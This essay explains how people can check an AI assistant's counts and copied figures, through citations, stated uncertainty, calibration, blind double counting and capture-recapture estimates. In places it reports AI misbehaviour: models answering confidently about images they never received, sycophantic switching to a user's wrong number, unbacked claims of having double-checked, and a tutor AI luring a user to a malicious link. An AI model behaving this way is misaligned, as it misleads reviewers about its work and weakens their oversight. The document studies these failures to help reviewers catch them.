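Suppose an assistant reports that a colony had 430 breeding pairs in 2025, according to a survey document. If it also gives the page and quotes the row, the reviewer can see whether the digits match. If it includes the column heading and the document's definition, the reviewer can also see whether the figure is for 2025 or 2024, and whether it is for breeding pairs or single birds. These three checks correspond to the three types of error in the emissions experiment: altered digits, values from the wrong cell and values that break the rules for what counts.

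The definition is the hardest for reviewers to use. The emissions workers missed most of the values that broke the rules, even with the rules in view. It might help if the assistant said how the figure meets the definition, for example that the document counts occupied nests and treats each as one pair, so that the reviewer has a specific claim to confirm. Even with a complete citation, a reviewer can miss a correction elsewhere in the document, because the quoted row looks the same whether or not a later page replaces it.

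Experiments on showing sources have had mixed results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Both results would make sense if sources help people who read them but only reassure everyone else.

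Many people probably don't read the sources an assistant links to. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links. In the group that saw the ordinary answers, the estimated rate of clicking a link was 2.7%, but the estimated rate of claiming to have used the linked sources was 74.7%. The statistical model behind these estimates can understate clicking if a few people do most of it, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a reviewer's statement that they read the source is weak evidence that they did.

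A quoted passage lets the reviewer see the source text without opening a link. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they tended to prefer excerpts to bare links. One liked an excerpt because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". The reviewer still needs a link to the full page, because an assistant can quote a table row accurately but leave out the heading that changes its meaning.

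### When explanations help

An explanation gives the reviewer more to examine but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Contradictions within an explanation could reduce over-reliance if people noticed them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that explanations help when they make checking much easier. They tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

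On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Solving a maze that size unaided takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick. A written version of the path ("left, up, right…") held the same information but did no better than the suggestion alone, because people had to trace every step themselves.

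In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate could well be above zero.

In the maze experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The bonus in the emissions experiment made no such difference, but the tasks differ. Anyone can trace a maze by trying harder, but extra effort doesn't help a worker who doesn't know what a technical term means.

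For a count of birds, marks on the photograph are like the highlighted path, and a paragraph describing where the birds are is like the written directions. But marks can't prove that a count is complete, because a missed bird has no mark, whereas a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The blue line also depended on software that could identify where the path had gone wrong, but an assistant counting birds can't identify which of its marks are wrong, although it may be able to show where it was unsure.

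### Showing two answers instead of one

An assistant can also show its doubt by giving more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On questions where the model had little confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to logic puzzles. Other people answered the same questions without this help. The results cover 122 questions, divided by whether the model's main answer was right.

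| | Accuracy without the two answers | Accuracy with them | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The second gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers interpret the pattern as over-reliance and report that people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model's main answer was wrong. But people who saw the two answers did no worse on those questions than people who didn't, so the suggestions don't seem to have done net harm. The two gains also may not differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference at 12 points, with an interval from about −2 to 26.

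On the questions where the model most needed help, adding a person hardly improved accuracy. Overall accuracy with the two answers was 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

A single suggestion can do more obvious damage. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers when it was right. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, although 77.5% of the AI's suggestions were right.

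Offering two answers helps most when the reviewer can easily tell which is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that suggestions worked well when they pointed people to something specific to look for in a long text. On some of the harder question sets, people seemed to fix on the first suggestion and overlook a correct second one. An assistant could report 430 birds if the dark shapes under a bush are rocks, and 460 if they are birds. The reviewer then knows to check the shapes, which they wouldn't know from "430 or 460 birds" alone.

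The same study tested splitting each question into parts and having people answer the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on every question about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. In one case, an AI tutor had tried to make a user click a malicious link, and the model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. A reviewer who approves marks one by one faces a similar risk, because checking each mark doesn't involve checking whether two photographs overlap.

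### Stated confidence and first-person doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* tested how an assistant's expressions of doubt affect people who can look things up. Exactly half of the AI's answers to the medical questions were right. In two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person or in an impersonal form.

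| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal ("It's unclear, but…") | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The people who saw the AI's plain answers did worse than those who had no AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, most of that gap disappeared, while the effect of doubt expressed impersonally was too small to distinguish from chance.

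When the researchers compared doubtful and plain answers within each group, agreement dropped more clearly with the impersonal wording, from 84.7% to 70.9%, so it would be a mistake to make too much of the pronoun.

The researchers added the doubt at random, so it was no guide to which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others. Because half of the AI's answers were right, the averages in the table also give a rough idea of how often people accepted the wrong ones:

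agreement with wrong answers = overall agreement − accuracy + 50%

This gives 67% for the group that saw no doubt and 52% for the first-person group. For right answers, the matching calculation gives 95% and 98%, so the doubt apparently didn't lead people to reject them.

Expressing doubt at random is much less useful when the assistant is good. If the assistant expressed doubt about its figures for a random half of the 1,000 photographs, it would flag 25 of the 50 seriously wrong figures and 475 sound ones. The reviewer would make 19 unnecessary checks for each useful one, and would probably soon learn to ignore the warnings.

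Confidence labels and percentages seem to have only small effects on people's first impressions. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer, on plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and low-confidence answers 3.62. They also gave right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The indicator influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would have made them check the answer.

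Chen and colleagues report that accuracy improved among people who saw the AI's confidence level. That group had only 18 people, and the result doesn't establish that showing confidence worked better than the study's other displays.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so that she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads it that way will check less, even though the figure doesn't record whether the answer was checked.

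A confidence level given with a count is also ambiguous. "430 birds, 95% confident" could mean that the assistant thinks it found 95% of the birds, that 430 has a 95% chance of being exactly right, or that 430 has a 95% chance of being close. In this photograph the assistant found 91% of the birds and the count is not exactly right, so the statement could be reasonable only under the third reading, and only if the assistant says how close.

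### Whether confidence matches accuracy

An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the figures it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A calibrated assistant can still be useless for deciding what to check. In the batch of 1,000 photographs, 95% of the figures are right. If the assistant labeled every figure "95% confident", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the labels would not help the reviewer find the 50 errors.

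The reviewer also needs *discrimination*, which means that confidence is lower on wrong figures than on right ones. Suppose the assistant divides the batch like this:

| Stated confidence | Photographs | Seriously wrong figures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 99% | 900 | 10 |

This assistant is also calibrated, but the reviewer can find 80% of the errors in a tenth of the photographs. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The assistant that always says 95% scores 0.5, and the one in the table scores 0.87.

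Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones depended heavily on the task. They asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and tested different methods of combining its answers and stated confidence. On 191 difficult questions of several kinds, the best method scored 0.81. On 306 conversations in which the model had to judge whether another AI was behaving deceptively, every method scored about 0.5. In one set of those conversations, the model was right only 59.4% of the time but remained highly confident.

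People can correct an overconfident assistant's percentages by comparing them with past results, but no correction can separate right answers from wrong ones if the assistant is equally confident in both. None of these tests involved counting, so anyone who wants to use an assistant's confidence to choose which photographs to check should first test it on photographs that people have carefully recounted.

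### Claims of having counted or checked

When an assistant says "I counted each bird and double-checked," it is describing what it did rather than judging how confident it is, and that description can be false even if the number is right.

In its published constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to convey no more and no less confidence than they have, and to be honest about what they did and didn't do. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, asks its models not to mislead users and to express uncertainty where it matters. Only tests can show whether the models follow these guidelines.

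In a test published in August 2025, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and recorded how often its models answered as though they could see them. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Even a 9% rate would be serious in a survey where some image files fail to load. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

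The same problem occurs in counting. In the tagging experiment, one model sometimes raised its count without adding a tag after being told to look again. It may have detected more objects, but a reviewer could not tell whether the new number came from a second look or a guess.

An assistant's claim that it checked its count should be given no weight unless it comes with a record, such as a second set of marks or the output of a program. Even a real second count adds little if the same assistant made both, because it may miss the same items twice.

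### When the reviewer proposes another number

A reviewer who doubts the assistant's figure may tell it so. Suppose the reviewer says they counted 380 birds, and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to 380. The two now agree, but the assistant's error has grown from 40 birds to 90. Their agreement is also not evidence for the reviewer's number, since the assistant only repeated it.

Giving way to a user like this is a form of *sycophancy*, which models should avoid under both companies' guidelines. SycEval, a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues, measured sycophancy by disputing three models' answers to maths and medical questions. The models changed to a wrong answer in 14.7% of cases and to a right one in 43.5%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. But they show why a test needs both kinds of challenge. An assistant that never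 changes its answer would never switch to a wrong one, but it would also ignore every valid correction.

An organisation can run such a test on its own photographs. It could start several fresh sessions from the same count of 430 birds, then tell the assistant in half of them that the reviewer got 380 and in the other half that the reviewer got 480. If the assistant's final answers average 400 and 450, they differ by 50 birds, which is half the difference between the two figures it was given. This comparison doesn't depend on which figure was closer to the truth.

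A disagreement is a reason to compare marks. The reviewer marked 30 birds that the assistant missed. An assistant that asked to see those 30 could add them and reach 460, which is closer to the true number than either original count. Accepting the reviewer's count or averaging the two would have made the assistant's count less accurate.

### A good report of an uncertain count

A poor report of the bird count might read "I carefully counted and double-checked: 430 birds (95% confident)". It sounds thorough but gives the reviewer nothing to test. A better report might look like this:

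> I marked 430 birds on the photograph and numbered each mark. The true count is likely between 430 and 490. People recounted 50 similar photographs, and in 45 of them the true count was between 0% and 14% higher than the number of marks. I counted every bird on the ground, including birds cut off by the edge of the photograph if the head is visible. Some dark shapes in the shade under the two bushes at the upper right could be birds or rocks. I counted only once, and nobody has recounted this photograph.

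The range runs upward from 430 because the assistant's errors in those earlier photographs were nearly always omissions. A symmetrical range of 410 to 450 would have excluded the true count of 470. The assistant also reports where the range comes from, so the reviewer can ask whether those 50 photographs were similar to this one. If they all showed open sand, they are weak evidence of how accurately the assistant counts a colony with bushes.

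The reviewer can now check the marks, search the shade and decide whether the counting rule suits the survey. If they find 24 more birds in the shade, as in the earlier calculation, the count of marked birds becomes 454. They should then report a range of 454 to 490. The extra birds raise the lower end of the range, but there may still be more to find.

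## Counting independently before comparing with the assistant

A reviewer who starts from the assistant's report sees a photograph with 430 marks already on it. The reviewer could instead count the birds before looking at the marks. This takes longer and is only worthwhile if the reviewer and the assistant miss different birds.

### Why a second reading needs independence

Suppose two people search the same work for errors and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both of them miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, more errors get past both. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*:

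share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two people each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, of the errors. The second person finds 90% of what the first one missed if their misses are independent, but only 45% at this correlation. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same errors, so the second reading finds nothing new.

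Counting blind prevents the correlated misses that occur when one reader has seen the other's answer, but not those that occur because some items are hard for everybody. Suppose a tenth of the birds in a colony sit in deep shade, where each reader misses 73% of them, and each reader misses 3% of the rest. Each reader then misses 10% overall. Even if neither influences the other, both miss the same 5.4% of the birds, almost as many as in the first example with a correlation of 0.5.

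In the photograph of 470 birds, the reviewer misses 90 and the assistant misses 40. If those misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about eight of the same birds. They both miss ten, so their misses are close to independent, with a correlation of about 0.05.

### Blind checks in census offices

Statistical agencies faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. In a census, clerks give each written answer, such as a description of someone's job, a category number, or code, and other clerks check the result. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) compares two ways of checking. In dependent verification, the second clerk sees the first code. In independent verification, at least one other clerk codes the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote decides the final code. The agency's rule of thumb was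 that dependent verification leaves half of the wrong codes unchanged.

Evidence for this came from a 1967 study of the 1965 Swedish census. Three especially skilled coders separately recoded a sample of census forms that had already gone through dependent verification, and Lyberg used their majority answer as the reference. The table gives the results for an easy item and a hard item in one part of the sample.

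| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes before the check | 19 of 1,147 | 80 of 548 |
| Wrong codes after the check | 9 | 53 |
| Errors removed | 53% | 34% |

The check worked worst on the item that needed the most judgement, as it did for the emissions workers who struggled with definitions. These figures probably make dependent verification look somewhat worse than it was, because some of the "wrong" codes matched one of the three skilled coders' answers and so were arguable. Still, the agency spent more than a fifth of the cost of coding on a check that left about half or more of the errors in place on these two items.

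*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports later experiments with similar results for coding, where checkers missed at least half of the errors. People who checked a list of homes did better, but they added only 81% of the homes missing from it. Beck and colleagues, who based their emissions experiment on this paper, also cite research on text labelling in which people who started from a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while people working alone made more random ones, which are much easier for a second reader to catch.

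A large American study complicates the case against dependent checks. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared several ways of checking the medical codes that clerks had assigned to causes of death, and used each to estimate how often the clerks were wrong.

| Who checked the original codes | Error rate found |
|---|---|
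| An expert who saw nobody else's codes (adjusted for the expert's own errors) | 4.27% |
| Two other coders, working independently | 3.75% |
| One coder who saw the original codes | 3.67% |
| An expert who saw the original codes and one other coder's | 3.05% |

The coders who saw the original codes found nearly as many errors as the independent system did. But they knew they were part of a special project and that somebody would review their work, whereas almost nobody had reviewed the checkers' work in earlier years. They also had to count ambiguous codes as errors, which earlier checkers could let pass. Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce these conditions every day without losing the savings that make dependent checking attractive. Their result suggests that people check more carefully when somebody checks them. In the two expert rows, the experts who saw other people's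 codes found fewer errors, which fits the usual worry about dependent checking.

### Typing everything twice

*Double entry* is a low-effort form of independent verification in which someone types each value twice and software lists where the two versions differ. In the alternative, visual checking, someone types the data once and then compares the screen with the paper.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets each using double entry, visual checking or single entry. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry. The errors gave 66% of the students who checked visually a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistent a questionnaire is.

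A later experiment, *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), found a much smaller advantage and also measured the time.

| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time that double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud alone | 2.0 times as many | 34% |
| Visual checking | 2.4 times as many | 45% |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 4.7 times as many | 60% |

I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 31 times and 2.4 times. When a method leaves very few errors, a few more or fewer change the ratio a lot. If double entry leaves one error and visual checking leaves 31, two more errors in double entry would cut the ratio to about ten. Double entry left fewer errors in both experiments, and the second showed that it takes noticeably longer.

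Double entry works so well because a typing error goes undetected only if the typist makes the same error twice. Suppose each typing of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the nine wrong digits are equally likely. The chance that both versions contain the same wrong digit is one in 90,000. Missing a bird is different because there is only one way to miss it, so two readers who overlook the same bird always agree.

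The method should therefore work better for copied figures than for counts. A reviewer can find the emissions figure in a company's report and type it before seeing the assistant's version, and software can then compare the two. This would catch altered digits and most values copied from the wrong cell. It wouldn't catch a misunderstanding that the reviewer and the assistant share, such as mistaking one country's emissions for the whole company's.

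### Estimating the birds that both readers missed

Two independent sets of marks can do more than reveal disagreements. They also provide an estimate of how many birds neither reader found.

| | Assistant marked it | Assistant missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marked it | 350 | 30 |
| Reviewer missed it | 80 | unknown |

The assistant's 430 birds serve as a test of the reviewer, who found 350 of them, or 81%. If the reviewer found the same share of all the birds in the photograph, then the reviewer's 380 birds are about 81% of the total:

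estimated total = first count × second count / matches = 380 × 430 / 350 ≈ 467

The readers marked 460 different birds between them, so the estimate implies that about seven more are missing. The unknown cell of the table gives the same answer directly:

missed by both ≈ found only by the reviewer × found only by the assistant / found by both = 30 × 80 / 350 ≈ 7

The true number is ten, and the true total is 470. The figure of 467 is closer to that total than either count or their average of 405.

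According to Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln invented it again in 1930 for waterfowl. They point out that it applies to any search by two or more people or agents for a finite number of items. The formula breaks down if there are no matches, because it then divides by zero. A version that Chapman published in 1951 avoids this by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

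estimated total = (first count + 1) × (second count + 1) / (matches + 1) − 1

This also gives 467 for the photograph. The two versions differ more when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp show that the widely used estimates are often too low.

With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts and *m* for the matches, the usual standard error is:

standard error = √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

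Here it is about 3 birds, so a 95% range would run from roughly 461 to 473.

Suppose the reviewer sees the assistant's marks before counting. The reviewer confirms 420 of them and adds five birds that the assistant missed, for a count of 425. The estimate becomes 425 × 430 / 420 ≈ 435, which is the number of different birds the two marked. The estimate leaves out the other 35 birds in the photograph. The standard error also falls to less than half a bird, so the result looks far more precise than the blind estimate although it is much further from the truth. Anyone who saw only the two tables of marks would probably prefer the wrong one, because the reviewer and the assistant agree so closely in it.

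### What can throw the estimate off

The estimate assumes that every match is right, every mark is on a real bird, and the two readers detect birds independently. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, also requires that the population doesn't change between the two counts and that every individual is equally likely to be seen. The population can't change between two readings of one photograph, but it may change between a count on the beach and a photograph taken an hour later.

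The table shows what happens to the example when one assumption fails at a time.

| Change to the example | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 467 | 470 |
| The assistant also marks 20 rocks | 489 | 470 |
| The software fails to match 10 birds that both readers marked | 481 | 470 |
| The reviewer sees the assistant's marks first | 435 | 470 |
| The colony has 50 more birds that are hidden from both readers | 467 | 520 |

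False marks and failed matches raise the estimate, while hidden birds and influence between the readers keep it too low. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible estimate may still be based on bad marks.

A reviewer can deal with false marks by checking each mark before doing the calculation. When false marks are too common for that, researchers can measure them separately. *Propagating observation errors to enable scalable and rigorous enumeration of plant population* describes a model for aerial images that combines image counts with ground data and corrects for plants that were missed, misclassified or counted twice.

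Hidden birds are a harder problem because neither reader can mark them. The estimate is also too low when some birds are merely hard to see. For example, a colony might have 1,000 birds, with a tenth in shade, and each reader might miss 73% of the shaded birds, as before. On average, each reader finds 900 birds, including about 854 that both find, so the estimate is 900 × 900 / 854 ≈ 948. The two readers have already marked 946 different birds, so the formula adds only two of the 54 they missed. Estimating the shaded and open areas separately would help, since birds within each area are more alike in how easy they are to see. In practice, it is safer to treat the two-observer estimate as a minimum, provided the marks and matches are sound.

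The same calculation works for errors in a batch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies it to two inspectors, using the numbers of defects that each found alone and that both found. Suppose two reviewers independently check all 1,000 figures, of which 50 are seriously wrong. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 errors. Together the reviewers have found 46, so they can expect about four more. If reviewers nearly always miss some kinds of error, such as a broken definition, the true number will be higher.

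All of this requires individual marks, so it doesn't work when the assistant returns only a total or a density map.

### Surveys that pair people with software

Wildlife researchers already have two people count independently and then compare their results. In work on detecting sea ducks, Brusa (2024) lists double-observer methods among the established ways to measure error in aerial surveys. Replacing one observer with software is a natural next step, although researchers have so far compared human and software counts to answer somewhat different questions.

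Delplanque (2024) compared rear-seat observers' counts with AI-assisted counts of photographs from an aerial survey of Comoé National Park in Ivory Coast. The photographs gave significantly higher population estimates for small species such as kob and warthog, and comparable estimates for the other main species. The researchers also looked for 200 randomly chosen sightings in the photographs. They attributed most of the disagreements to vegetation blocking the view, sightings they couldn't find in the images, and suspected miscounts by the observers. This kind of follow-up explains why two counts differ. But similar population estimates can come from quite different sets of animals, so agreement between the estimates doesn't show how many animals both methods missed.

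In *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study of chimpanzees in the dense forest of Taï National Park, the detector missed about 1,100 (36.77%) of the chimpanzee instances that a person had marked. The person could look at the frames before and after each image, while the detector processed one frame at a time. The detector also sometimes marked two animals as one, such as a mother carrying an infant. A two-observer estimate would also need the number of chimpanzees that the detector found and the person missed. That estimate would probably still be too low because so many animals were behind leaves.

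A second source can also be a record that doesn't rely on the image. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) compares automated detections of rooftop solar panels with an official registry, and doesn't treat a missing detection as proof that no panel exists. A registry is attractive as a second list because shadows and other things that hide a panel from a camera shouldn't affect whether its owner registered it.

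### A procedure for counting blind

For a photograph, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Before anyone counts, the team writes down what to include and how large a difference will trigger a third reading.
2. The reviewer counts without seeing the assistant's figure, marks or list of doubtful areas. Software saves the count and the marks so that nobody can change them later.
3. The assistant counts the same photograph without seeing the reviewer's result.
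4. Software reveals both counts, matches the marks and lists the ones that only one reader made.
5. If the difference is within the limit, the team applies a rule that it chose in advance, such as keeping every mark that survives a quick check. If the difference is larger, a third reader who knows neither total counts the photograph.
6. The team keeps all of the original counts alongside the final figure.

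The limit in the first step is called a *tolerance*. The team should set it beforehand because a reviewer who has seen the two numbers can nearly always think of a reason to accept the difference. Two careful counts of a large colony will almost never match, so a tolerance of zero would send almost every photograph to a third reader. Copied figures need no tolerance, since two correct copies are identical.

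How well a tolerance works depends on how precise the readers are. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 60 birds and the assistant's have one of 30, and the errors are independent, then:

standard deviation of the difference = √(60² + 30²) ≈ 67 birds

The next table applies this to the batch of 1,000 photographs. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that sound counts are right on average, and that the assistant's 50 seriously wrong counts are 100 birds too low on average. The last row uses more precise readers, with standard deviations of 15 and 10.

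| Tolerance | Third readings for sound counts | Wrong counts caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 birds | 433 | 39 |
| 100 birds | 129 | 25 |
| 130 birds | 50 | 16 |
| 50 birds, precise readers | 5 | 50 |

When readers count imprecisely, no tolerance works well, because a narrow one sends nearly half of the batch to a third reader and a wide one misses most of the errors. A blind count by someone who is guessing is therefore a poor check, even if it is independent. If one reader usually counts lower than the other, the team should compare each difference with that usual gap instead of with zero.

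When a decision depends on a threshold, such as the 25% minimum for tumour cells, readings of 24% and 27% are worth checking a third time because they fall on opposite sides of it. Readings of 60% and 75% may not need another check, since both are well above the minimum.

Comparing the marks can reveal disagreements that comparing the totals would miss. Two readers could each count 430 birds but have only 395 in common. Their totals would match, but each would have found 35 birds that the other missed, for a combined total of 465.

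### What the third reader should do

Census offices developed an efficient version of the third reading. In the 1970 censuses in Sweden and the United States, a third coder worked only on the answers where the first two disagreed. Lyberg explains that where they agreed, a third code couldn't have changed the majority, so it would have wasted money.

The majority isn't always right. Lyberg cites tests in which the majority code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. In the study of death certificates, when the coders split two to one, the independent expert agreed with the majority in only about 80% of cases. The expert agreed with the third coder in 23%, which includes some cases where both codes were acceptable. Two coders who stop reading the instructions too early can also outvote a better one. In a bird count, two readers who forget that the survey excludes chicks will outvote the one who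 remembered.

Three readers will usually give three different numbers, so counts rarely produce a majority. The team could take the middle number, but that doesn't help when everyone misses birds. If a third person counted 400 birds in the photograph, the middle number would be 400, which is worse than the assistant's 430. If the first two readers marked the birds they counted, it is more useful for the third reader to inspect the 110 places that only one of them marked. The software should hide who made each mark, so that the third reader doesn't favour the assistant or the colleague. In this example, every disputed mark is on a real bird, so the final count is 460.

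The third reader would then report 460 as the number of birds found and 467 as the estimated total. The two figures measure different things, and someone who later checks the photograph will find 460 marks.

### Does answering first improve the final answer?

In this procedure, the reviewer who counted first does not make the final decision. Many systems instead ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's answer and let them revise. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. An experiment published by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021 found that such steps can reduce over-reliance.

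Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested this step in an online experiment, also published in 2021. Participants read a defendant's profile and judged how likely the person was to be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the profile, while others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and then revised it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

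Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, re-analysed the data and separated two ways people lose accuracy. *Reliance loss* occurs when people follow the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* occurs when they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

Suppose a reviewer and an assistant disagree about 100 photographs, and the assistant is closer to the truth in 70 of them. One reviewer might adopt the assistant's count in 90 cases, including all of those 70, and end up with the better count 80 times. That reviewer's only problem is following the assistant too often. Another might adopt the assistant's count in exactly 70 cases, but it is the better count in only 50 of them. This reviewer ends up with the better count 60 times, and would have done better by copying the assistant every time.

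To compare the two losses, Guo and colleagues express them as shares of the largest possible gain from combining the person's answers with the AI's:

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the best score expected from choosing between the two answers, and *B* is the score people actually got. *Rᵐ* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as those people did. *R*₀ is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever is better. The first reviewer above has a reliance loss of 20/30 and no discrimination loss. The second has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 40/30.

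In the re-arrest data, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The number of times they followed the AI was closer to the right number, but they were no better at telling when it was right and they were wrong. The analysis treats every decision as a choice between two answers. Someone checking a count can also settle on a number in between, a case Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

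Other experiments also suggest that answering first gives people limited protection. In the experiments on meals for diabetics and on crowds, people gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, but they still often changed them to be closer to the AI's.

I think the main benefit of counting first is that it leaves a record. The reviewer may well give in after seeing the assistant's 430, but a third reader can still use the saved count of 380 and its 30 extra birds. A system that overwrites the first answer with the revised one loses this benefit.

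### Letting the assistant read second

A team could also have the person count everything and use the assistant only as a check. If neither sees the other's result, it doesn't matter who counts first, because the team ends up with the same two counts.

The order matters when the second reader sees the first reader's answer. Lyberg gives an example with two groups of coders, one of which gets 10% of codes wrong and the other 20%. If checking removes half of the errors whichever group does it, 10% of the codes are still wrong when the weaker group codes and the better group checks, but only 5% are wrong when the better group codes. Lyberg reports that planners suggested having the better group code for two Swedish censuses and that managers resisted, presumably because it seems odd to have the weaker staff check the stronger. By the same reasoning, if the assistant is the more accurate counter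 and one of the two must see the other's work, the assistant should count first. The argument assumes that the second reader catches the same share of errors in both arrangements, which may not be true when one reader is a person and the other is a program.

An assistant that counts second must also do so without knowing the first count, because a chatbot may change its answer to match a count that the user mentions. The reviewer should start a new session, upload the photograph without any marks and ask for a count.

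Using the assistant as the second reader adds the least work where people already count. The rear-seat observers in an aerial survey make their estimates anyway, so the software adds only the time people spend on its images and on the disagreements. That time can be substantial. The AI-assisted count in Comoé included three rounds of human verification and took 111 hours of human work, though Delplanque reports that a fully manual count would have taken far longer.

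If the team bought the assistant to save counting time, it loses that saving when a reviewer counts every photograph before seeing the assistant's results. At 72 birds a minute, the reviewer needs about 5.3 minutes to mark 380 birds. If all 1,000 photographs were this crowded, counting them would take 88 hours, compared with 33 hours for a two-minute look at each of the assistant's results.

Suppose again that 5% of the assistant's counts are seriously wrong, and that a blind count would catch every one of them. If an error wastes 60 minutes, the blind count saves an average of 3 minutes per photograph but takes 5.3, so it isn't worth doing. It would break even if an error wasted about 106 minutes. If the two-minute look already catches 80% of the errors, the blind count takes another 3.3 minutes to catch the remaining 20%, and breaks even only if an error wastes about five and a half hours.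 If the quick look catches only half of the errors, as the Swedish rule of thumb suggests, the blind count breaks even at a little over two hours.

Some versions of this check take less work. A reviewer can write down a rough guess before seeing the assistant's count, which takes only seconds, or count one quarter of the photograph blind and compare the result with the assistant's marks in that quarter. For a large batch, counting a random sample of whole photographs blind usually makes more sense.

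## Checking a random sample and correcting the total

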